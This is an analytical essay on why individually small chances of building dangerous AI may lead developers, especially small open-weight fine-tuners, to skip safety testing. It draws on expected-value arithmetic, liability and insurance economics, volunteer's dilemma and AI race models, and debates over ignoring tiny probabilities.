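# Why individually negligible chances of building dangerous AI lead developers to neglect safety

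## The reasoning and the developers it concerns

A few leading laboratories train the most capable AI models. Many more small developers, such as individuals, academic groups, start-ups and volunteer projects, build or modify AI with far fewer resources. Some researchers worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse. A small developer may think its own system is very unlikely to cause one, and so see little reason to spend resources on prevention. If thousands of developers think the same way, the small risks they each ignore may add up to one worth preventing.

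Suppose that three people have downloaded a language model, trained it further on chemistry papers so that it answers laboratory questions better, and now want to publish the result for anyone to use. They could first spend a month finding out whether it would help somebody make a nerve agent. Their reasoning against doing so might run like this:

1. The chance that our model will ever play a part in a catastrophe is tiny, perhaps one in a million.
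2. Safety work could remove at most that tiny chance, and probably only part of it.
3. The work would certainly cost us a month and some of our money.
4. So small a reduction in risk is not worth that cost.

Conclusion: we should publish without the safety work.

Premise 4 does not follow from the other three, because removing a small chance of a very large loss can be worth a lot of money. Safety work is worth doing when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *r* is the fraction of that chance the work would remove, *L* is the loss as the team counts it, and *C* is the cost of the work. A tiny *p* is enough to rule out the work only if *L* is not enormous, and a team that thinks mainly of its own losses will put a modest figure on *L*.

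AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the clearest published version of the reasoning. In its example, someone must choose between deploying the largest model to date and trying to call the project off. They believe that models become a threat to humanity at some size, but they don't know which size, and they give this model a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore worth less than a tenth of a career to them, while stopping would badly hurt their career, so they deploy. If stopping meant losing their career, it would make sense to them only if they valued humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. With the chemistry team's one-in-a-million chance, the threshold would be a million careers.

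Being small makes premise 1 easier to believe, but the person in that example is not a small developer, and employees of a leading laboratory can reason in the same way about their own contribution. The essay *AI Risk and the Rational Voter* supposes that an average lab worker adds 0.001% to the risk of extinction, and says it is plausibly rational for the worker to "round that to zero" when the incentives to carry on are so strong.

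Real developers have put parts of the argument in writing. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the open. When critics raised safety concerns, Leahy responded with a public justification, EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) reported in July 2021. *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that GPT-3 already existed without disaster, so models of its scale "are not world-endingly dangerous". It adds that if unpaid volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, just about anyone could. The group's main reason for the release was that researchers without much money needed large models for safety research. It also said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system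 might do. EleutherAI's position shows that a developer can sincerely hold premise 1 and still care about safety.

### Models, open weights and safety work

A large AI model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights, or parameters, are the strengths of the connections between them. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a three-person team cannot do it.

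Changing a finished model is far cheaper. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as the chemistry team did. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

All this requires access to somebody else's model. Some companies keep their model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people adopt such models, uses the term "open-weight" regardless of the licence or how much the developer discloses. The usual definition of "open-source" is stricter and also requires information about the training data.

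Most sharing of open-weight models happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 146 models there descended from a single IBM language model, many of them made by open-source developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) describes a layer of such developers, who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models before end users receive them. Users with no listed affiliation accounted for 38.7% of the downloads in the study. These developers work between the laboratories that train the original models and the firms that build products from the modified versions. Other small developers work outside this layer. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists small private companies that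 were trying to build AI able to reason across a wide range of domains.

Two kinds of catastrophe matter here. The first is misuse, in which people use a model to do things like make a biological or chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The chemistry team's extra training might make that easier, as might a hobbyist's removal of a model's refusals. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that the systems of the time could not yet do this, but that they were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously. Open weights make both kinds harder to contain, because a developer cannot recall them after release or monitor how people use them.

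The chemistry team could take the precautions that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*: testing during development, assessing social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that fails. A team that publishes weights can also document what it changed and what it tested, or restrict access, for instance by vetting users or running the model on its own servers. But testing takes time and expertise, delay lets others publish first, and restricting access drives away users and leaves the team paying for servers.

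Much of this cost is no lower for a small developer. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers tested the open-weight model gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattack, and compared the results with other models. Three people with a chemistry model would need much the same skills to run a comparable test, but would have almost none of the resources.

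### Four thoughts that lead to the same decision

The chemistry team might skip its safety work for any of four reasons. People often conflate them, but they concern different parts of the calculation and require different evidence.

"My system will almost certainly not be dangerous" is a claim about *p*, and for most small developers it may be true. Surveys of researchers' estimates bear on it, as do measures of how close small projects come to the leading models. Whether a very small chance permits anyone to do nothing is a separate question. Philosophers disagree about it, and experiments show how people behave when they face rare risks.

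The replaceability argument, "someone else would build it anyway", doesn't depend on the chance of danger being small. A developer could think its model very dangerous and still argue that releasing it makes almost no difference if a rival would publish the same thing a week later. AI Impacts points out that if many people expect others to deploy a dangerous system, each has a reason to deploy it, including those who would have refused had the choice been theirs alone. The record of open-model releases is the natural test of this argument, since it shows how soon others followed and how much risk a release added beyond what people could already do (its marginal risk).

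The team may also think that preventing harm is the job of those before or after it in the chain. The laboratory upstream should have made the base model safe, and the company downstream should check whatever it sells. This view can be a prediction that others will catch the problem, which lowers *r*, or a moral claim that the team has no duty to act. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the related tendency of people to feel less responsible when others could also act. Experiments on this tendency are relevant here, as are the philosophical problem of many hands and interviews in which developers describe their duties.

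Sometimes other parties have good reason to do the safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. Either side can pay for safety training, but only the firms lose money when the chatbot gives bad advice. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its work. Tsoy leaves catastrophes out of the model. The firms' investment also depends on customers or regulators being able to punish them, and a team of three that gives its model away has no customers to lose.

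The last phrase, "the loss would fall mostly on others", concerns *L*. Economists call a loss that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a faulty brake part, which endangers pedestrians who never bought the car. They add that a company can't lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the benefits of slowing down for safety also go to society at large, while the developer itself bears the competitive disadvantage.

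As an invented example, suppose the chemistry team's model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million deaths, and a month of testing would halve that chance and cost $20,000. Testing then saves half a life in expectation, which is worth $5 million to anyone who values a life at $10 million. If the team counts only its own assets, say $1 million, the same testing is worth fifty cents. The probability is the same in both calculations, so the economics of liability and externalities matters to the whole argument at least as much as any estimate of *p*.

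### How the reasoning differs from racing

A better-known explanation for neglected safety is that developers race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal account. In its model, several teams with given levels of capability compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Competition lowers safety because every team can improve its chance of winning by being less safe.

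A racing developer cuts safety because it hopes to win, while the chemistry team cuts it because it thinks its own chance of building dangerous AI is negligible. The two explanations seem at first to predict opposite effects of size. If racing is the cause, safety should suffer most among the leaders, who could win, while a tiny team with no hope of winning has no reason to rush. If the cause is the belief that one's own chance is negligible, the smallest developers should neglect safety most, and a laboratory that believes its next model could be the dangerous one should take the most care.

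In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weaker teams take greater risks when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. If there are two teams and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses only 0.1. The weak team takes the risk because its rival might be even weaker. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins and its safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a three-person team that knows it is far behind doesn't affect the outcome.

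An experiment offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one that moved them 50% further but raised their own risk of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe step less often, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. Both players could still win, and whoever took the unsafe step bore its risk, so the results apply more to runners-up in a race than to developers who are not in one.

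Small teams also have less money for everything, so their low spending on safety is weak evidence about their reasons. Better evidence is how a developer responds when its rivals disappear. One that was racing can then slow down without falling behind, but one that thought its own risk negligible has no new reason to take more care.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a version of this comparison for three leading laboratories. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake, but each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Gan compares the chance of catastrophe when the laboratories race with the chance under a common speed limit, and attributes the difference to two causes, the contest for the prize and the uncounted harm to the other laboratories. Averaged over the order in which Gan removes the causes, the contest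 explains 65% of the difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Gan offers these as illustrative scenarios, not estimates. Even so, ending the race among these laboratories would leave the second cause in place, and small developers share it.

### Three claims to test

The worry about small developers combines three claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

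The first is that developers really do think their own chances are negligible and treat that as a reason to do less about safety. The argument is easy to write down, but developers may rarely reason this way in practice.

The claim that this reasoning lowers safety effort is separate from the claim that developers accept it. A team might believe every premise and still test its model, out of conscience or to protect its reputation. Or it might skip the tests because it can't afford them, and mention the small chance of building dangerous AI only when somebody asks.

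The strongest objection is to the last claim, that the combined result is dangerous. Most small developers may be right that their own chances of building dangerous AI are negligible, in which case the few leading developers are the ones who should take precautions. GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on collective action problems, distinguishes outcomes that depend on a single actor from those that depend on some combination of actors. If any one careless release could cause a catastrophe, every additional developer adds to the risk, but if only the most capable models could, thousands of small developers working well behind the leaders may add almost no risk, however little they spend on safety.

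## How small risks add up and who pays for them

Suppose that *n* developers each release one model, and that each release has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens with the others. One release passes safely with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *n* releases pass safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

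1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1,000 developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. If each of them released a model with that risk every year, the chance over ten years would be 63%. At the chemistry team's risk of one in a million, though, the combined chance from 1,000 releases would be only 0.1%.

Developers' risks are unlikely to be independent, since many developers modify the same few base models. In the extreme case, all 1,000 start from one base model, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous in everybody's hands and is otherwise harmless. The chance that at least one release is dangerous is then the same as each developer's own chance, 1 in 10,000, because either all the releases are dangerous or none is. With ten unrelated base models, the combined chance would be about 0.1%.

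Uncertainty about AI in general has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that models of this kind cannot cause a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that they can, in which case each release has a 1% chance of causing one. Each developer again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is now about 1%, and adding more developers could not raise it above 1%.

The combined chance is also lower if most developers' true *p* is zero. If 990 of the 1,000 pose no danger and the other ten each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the combined chance is 0.1%. But if 1 in 10,000 is the average across all 1,000, those ten each have a 1% chance and the combined chance is 9.6%, almost the same as when all 1,000 pose an equal risk. Safety work by the other 990 would still achieve nothing. Who needs to take care therefore depends on how many developers have a real chance of building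 something dangerous, and that number can't be worked out from a formula.

### What a precaution is worth, and to whom

If a firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss (equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each), a precaution that halves that chance is worth $500 million to society. It is worth only $500 to owners who can lose no more than the firm's $10 million in assets. The owners would therefore lose money on a precaution that costs between $500 and $500 million, even though society would benefit from it.

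That calculation assumes the owners care only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption about AI companies but call it a kind of worst case, since a company's other motives nearly always push towards more care. Even slight concern for others makes a difference when the precaution is cheap. An owner who gave strangers' losses 1/25,000 of the weight of their own would spend $20,000 on the precaution. Spending $50 million would require a weight of one tenth, which is more than most people give to strangers' losses.

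AI Impacts gives the example of someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe that AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from humanity, and this concerns them, but hiring one adds so little to the problem that they won't pay the extra $9,900 to avoid it.

The number of other developers barely changes how much one developer's precaution lowers the overall risk. If 1,000 developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of building dangerous AI, the combined chance is about 9.5%. A developer that eliminates its own chance lowers the combined chance by about 0.009 percentage points, compared with 0.01 points if it were the only developer. So if each developer counts the whole loss, a precaution worth taking when there are 1,000 developers is generally also worth taking when there is only one. Developers neglect safety because each counts only its share of the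 loss, and adding up the risks only shows how much harm that neglect could do.

The number of developers does matter when they can share a precaution. Halving the risk of all 1,000 developers would be worth about $464 billion. A set of tests that cost $1 billion to build and was then free for anyone to run would be well worth building for 1,000 developers but not for one, so governments or large funders have a reason to pay for it.

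### What liability and insurance can repair

Developers can be made to pay for the harm they cause only up to the value of their assets, which limits liability as a remedy. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. He pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as they would treat one of $30,000.

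In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident costs *L*, society does best when the injurer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But a risk-neutral injurer with assets *A* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below a certain level of assets it takes none. It also takes up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

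The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability an injurer pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that negligence gives poor injurers a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees them from liability. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the firm only half of its expected payment of $1,000. Under negligence, it would save the firm the full $1,000 if courts counted it as due care, but that is still far less than $500 million.

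Compulsory insurance can do much better if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. A fair premium for full cover against the $10 trillion loss would be $1 billion. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $500 million, so the firm would save as much as its precaution is worth. If the insurer can't see how careful firms are, it must charge careful and careless ones the same. A fully insured firm then has nothing to gain from care, and in Shavell's model it takes none, which is often worse than leaving it uninsured.

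Shavell expects insurers to verify equipment more easily than behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators. AI testing has elements of both. An insurer could check that a developer had run a certain test, but would struggle to judge how hard the developer had tried to get dangerous answers from the model.

The larger obstacle is that a firm with $10 million cannot pay a $1 billion premium. An insurer could not pay out $10 trillion either, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim. Partial cover is more realistic. If the law required $1 billion of cover, the premium would be $100,000, and halving the risk would save the firm $50,000. That would pay for a $20,000 test, but not for anything on the scale of what leading laboratories do.

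Such requirements also shut out some people whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that a person's benefit may not be money, or may arrive too late to pay the premium. A free open-weight model is an extreme case, because most of its benefit goes to its users. Shavell also proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A minimum of $10 trillion would exclude every company that trains AI.

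Shavell's 1986 article also considers extending liability to a richer party, setting safety rules and imposing criminal penalties. Extending liability works only if the richer party can control the injurer, and a laboratory that has published a model's weights can't control what a three-person team does with them. Safety rules apply to rich and poor developers alike, but the regulator must know which precautions to require. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose, but at a high cost to society.

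### When one volunteer would be enough

If all 1,000 developers build on the same base model, one of them could test whether it helps people make nerve agents, publish the result and spare the others the work. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses situations like this, in which a single volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone. Each of *n* people gains *b* if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer gives up *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Everyone would rather leave the job to somebody else, but if they all do, nobody gets *b*.

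Suppose that everyone stays out with the same probability, *q*. Volunteering yields *b* − *c* for certain. Staying out yields *b* unless the other *n* − 1 people stay out too, so on average it yields *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). People will choose at random between the two only if both are worth the same, which requires *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

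If volunteering costs a fifth of what each person gains, the chances are:

| Number of developers | Chance that any one of them volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards a limit of *c*/*b*, here 20%. On average each person ends up with only *b* − *c*, the same as if they had done the job themselves. Diekmann connected this kind of failure with diffusion of responsibility, and Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found lower rates of volunteering in larger groups. Diekmann (1993) notes that the game also has *n* equilibria in which one particular person volunteers and the rest stay out, but that people usually can't reach them without coordination. One way to coordinate would be to name a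 tester in advance, perhaps the laboratory that published the base model.

Small developers may not face the volunteer's dilemma at all. For the firm with $10 million in assets, halving the risk is worth $500, but the test costs $20,000. Because *c* is forty times *b*, no one volunteers, however many such firms there are. A laboratory with $100 billion to lose would value the same precaution at $5 million and would willingly pay for the test. The dilemma therefore describes a few rich laboratories, each hoping another will do the work, better than it describes many small developers.

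### Well-meaning developers who misjudge

So far the problem has been that developers give too little weight to other people's losses. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that developers who cared only about the common good would also release too much if each acted on its own judgement.

Suppose that 20 developers could each release the same model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 64%. To reduce that to 5%, each developer would have to be wrong only about once in 390 cases.

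Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. Likewise, the developer that goes ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the harm. If a developer knows that 19 others considered the same release and held back, it should take their restraint as evidence that it has missed something.

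Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity would discourage developers from going ahead alone. If the 20 developers took a majority vote and made their mistakes independently, the chance of a wrong release would fall below one in a billion. But if they relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong together 5% of the time, and voting would not reduce that risk.

Waiting for agreement can block beneficial releases. If 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a good release harmful, and any of them can veto it, they will block it 64% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. Most small releases are probably harmless, so for these it is good that developers act on their own judgement,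 and a general veto would do damage. The case for conformity is strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, as it might be when releasing the weights of a very capable model.

The same arithmetic partly supports the replaceability argument. A developer that correctly sees the danger and holds back prevents the release only if the other 19 hold back too, which happens 38% of the time. With 1,000 developers who are each wrong 5% of the time, it practically never happens. One developer's restraint is then almost useless, but better information for all of them could still prevent the release.

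### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

Economists and others who model AI races disagree about the effect of adding developers. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, extra teams can make a disaster more likely. If two teams don't know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, each sets its safety level at half its own capability. With *n* teams, each sets it at 1/*n* of its capability, because beating more rivals requires giving up more safety. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner's safety level, which is the chance of avoiding disaster, averages 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

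Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets the opposite result. In the model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. The technology causes a catastrophe at some unknown level of looseness, so the overall risk depends only on the loosest developer. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. Each developer's chance of winning is its looseness raised to the power *α*, divided by the sum of the same quantity across all developers. When *α* is high, a developer that is slightly looser than the others is almost certain to win. Everyone values a catastrophe at −1 and losing the competition at 0, and *π* is the value of the prize to the developer that wants it most.

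Any developer that is stricter than the loosest one can relax a little without adding to the risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium, therefore, all of them are equally loose, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose that is. Polborn works an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. With *N* developers, the odds of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium short of full recklessness are

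*απ*(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + *π*)).

If winning would gain a developer a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe (*π* = 0.1) and *α* is 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two developers, 2.6% with ten and 0.3% with 100. If *α* is 30, the chances are 42%, 21% and 2.9%. The risk falls as developers are added because slightly loosening restrictions is less likely to decide who wins, while each developer would still die in a catastrophe. Polborn's result is fragile, though, because it is also always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions.

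In Polborn's model, 1,000 equally loose developers create no more risk than one, because they all share the same unknown threshold, so their risks are perfectly correlated. A developer that stays well below the loosest developer's level adds no risk, which formalizes the view that only the leaders need to take precautions. That view fits loss of control better than misuse, because someone who wants to make a nerve agent may prefer a weaker model without safeguards to a stronger one with them.

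*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whatever has worked best for others. Those who skip safety move *s* times as fast but have a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster in which they lose their winnings. When the end of the race is near, developers as a group do better with safety if *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads only if *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these thresholds, developers learn to skip safety even though they would all be better off if nobody did.

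Han and colleagues found that this harmful range widens with more competitors, because at least one of them is then more likely to skip safety and win. Below 33%, skipping safety is better for the developers as a group, and they warn against over-regulation in that range. But they count only the developers' own gains and losses, and people living near a disaster would see a 33% chance of one very differently.

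Developers' circumstances affect whether they can escape such traps by agreement. Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would prefer that everyone took care but each gains by taking less. They expect cooperation when companies trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little when others break the agreement and gains little by breaking it. Three or four leading laboratories can at least watch one another and negotiate, while thousands of small developers, many of them anonymous, have little basis for trust. A hobbyist who isn't trying to win a market, though, gives up very little by cooperating.

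### Do developers already bear the risk themselves?

AI developers who caused human extinction would die too, so they cannot impose that risk only on other people. Matthew Barnett raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, in reply to Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* Sharpe had argued that everyone might privately think it is madness to race towards human-level AI and still not want to be the one urging caution. Barnett replied that both the dangers and the main benefits, such as higher incomes and faster medical progress, would be widely shared. On this view, a laboratory weighing its own interests already takes into account much of what matters to society, and laboratories race because they disagree about the facts.

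Carl Shulman, answering Barnett in the same discussion, argued that a developer in competition counts only "the increment of risk over their competitor", not the whole risk it takes. If a rival already creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, a laboratory that would create 11% weighs one extra percentage point against the prospect of bankruptcy, or of a rival it distrusts controlling the technology. The next laboratory then compares itself with that 11%. Shulman was writing about companies and states that might win, so the argument doesn't directly apply to a team of three.

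Barnett is right that sharing the danger need not distort a decision if the benefits are shared in the same proportion. Someone who gets one eight-billionth of both the benefits and the harm can weigh them correctly. But a developer that skips a test keeps all the time and money it saves, while most of the harm from extinction, as AI Impacts points out, falls on others. And if misuse killed a million people somewhere else, the developer would probably survive. Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against slowing AI as a whole than against a month of safety testing.

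### When skipping the work is the right decision

Neglecting safety work is sometimes efficient, because the work is worth doing only when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. A $20,000 test that halves the chance of a $10 trillion loss breaks even when *p* is four in a billion. For a model fine-tuned to write limericks, *p* is probably lower than that, and the developer would be right to skip the test. The cost of testing also includes delay. If a month's wait would deprive users of $10 million in benefits, the test is worthwhile only when *p* is above about two in a million.

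A developer above the break-even point may still skip the test because it ignores losses that fall on others or because it underestimates its chance of building dangerous AI. Suppose two firms each have a true chance of 1 in 10,000, which makes the test worth $500 million to society. The first firm knows its chance but counts only the $10 million it would lose itself, so it values the test at $500. The second counts the whole $10 trillion loss but believes its chance is one in a billion, so it values the test at $5,000. Neither firm will pay the $20,000 that the test costs.

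Better information would change the second firm's mind but would not affect the first. Liability could influence the first firm, up to the value of its assets, but would have little effect on the second, which never expects to cause harm. Compulsory insurance might work on both, because an insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge the second firm for it whatever the firm believed.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that too many people in AI don't want to slow down because they don't believe in the risks. He said some may not care about the risks either. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to expect disbelief among developers who go ahead with a dangerous release, since those who judged the danger correctly are more likely to have held back.

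But a third firm might also believe that its chance is one in a billion, and be right. The test would then be worth $5,000 to society and cost $20,000, so the firm is right to skip it. This firm believes and does the same things as the mistaken firm, and an outsider could tell them apart only with evidence about what their models can do.

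## Whether a very small chance of catastrophe may be ignored

A developer may be wrong to ignore its chance of causing a catastrophe, even if that chance really is tiny. The best-known argument for this is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes five mistakes people make in judging how much their own acts matter. They assign everyone who contributes an equal share of the result. They look only at the effects of a single act when several acts together do the harm. They also ignore very small chances, very small effects on very many people, and effects too slight to notice.

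Parfit accepts that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would be badly wrong. The expected number of deaths (the chance multiplied by the number who would die) is one millionth in the first case and one in the second.

Parfit's other reason for counting such small risks is that engineers run them many times. Suppose that each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, and that engineers ignore all chances that small. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, they would run the risk a million times in the first ten days, and a catastrophe in that time would be more likely than not. Repetition can therefore make a catastrophe likely if everyone ignores small chances, although, as with developers'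 releases, it doesn't make any single repair more valuable.

Parfit first used the engineer example in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a journal replying to two essays that claimed utilitarians should ignore very tiny chances and so had no reason to vote. By one estimate, a voter in a large, closely divided American state had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. The country then had 200 million people. If the better candidate would benefit the average American by $100, the vote has an expected benefit of $200, of which the voter's own share is a ten-thousandth of a cent. Voting is therefore worthwhile for an altruistic person but not for a selfish one. Similarly, a safety test can be worth fifty cents to an AI developer and millions of dollars to everyone else.

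### Why expected value should decide

Both examples assume that people should choose the act with the highest expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses a defence of this rule based on repeated gambles. Somebody who follows the rule through many gambles will almost certainly get an average result close to the expected value of each. This defence isn't much use if a catastrophe would end the series. Kosonen also describes a series in which following the rule almost certainly turns out terribly. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity an almost non-existent chance of an astronomical number of happy planets in exchange for fifty years of agony, and someone who maximises expected value accepts every time.

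The other defence derives the rule from four conditions on rational preference. One of them, independence, requires that if X is better than Y, then any chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided everything else stays the same. If safety is better than catastrophe, then removing even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is an improvement. Treating that chance as zero violates independence. Kosonen notes that the four conditions also imply a limit on how good or bad any outcome can count as being, so someone who accepts them does not have to take Satan's offer at every size of prize.

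### The case for a cut-off

In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. A person who maximised expected money would pay everything they own to play, even though they would have a half chance of winning only $2. In Pascal's Mugging, a related case, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. However little one believes him, he can name a prize big enough that paying him has the higher expected value.

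*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) concludes that people who follow expected value in such situations will probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The philosopher Nicholas Smith also answers the St Petersburg game by ignoring small enough probabilities.

Rejecting a cut-off and following the expected-value rule also has an ugly consequence. One can start with a sure benefit and repeatedly exchange it for one that is slightly less likely but far larger. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after enough of them one is left with almost no chance of something enormous. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory that rejects such trades must either refuse a huge potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk,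 or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, and these consequences are ugly as well. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the natural wish to refuse all such trades is untenable in its full generality.

In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen cites proposed cut-offs of 1 in 10,000 from Buffon, 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Monton. Monton's cut-off is high enough to dismiss the mugger, but no developer could use it to dismiss a one-in-a-million chance, which is two billion times as large.

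Under the de minimis principle, risk regulators may ignore a risk that is small enough. A common limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death over a lifetime. The practical argument for the principle is that regulators don't have time to examine every risk, and removing a very small one often costs more than it is worth. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* adds that evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability to zero. That argument may appeal to a developer who can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a billion, but rounding down is risky if the developer also can't tell one in a million from one in 10,000.

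### Many people under one cut-off

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that a limit below which risks may be ignored has no place in a theory of how people should choose. Whether a risk falls below the limit depends on how many people and decisions one considers together. Suppose a chemical poses a risk small enough to ignore in each of many towns, but will almost certainly kill somebody in at least one of them. If each town applies the principle separately, together they ignore a nearly certain death. Applying it to the whole population means considering everyone the chemical will ever affect, as well as other chemicals introduced later. The principle was supposed to save effort, but no real regulator could do this.

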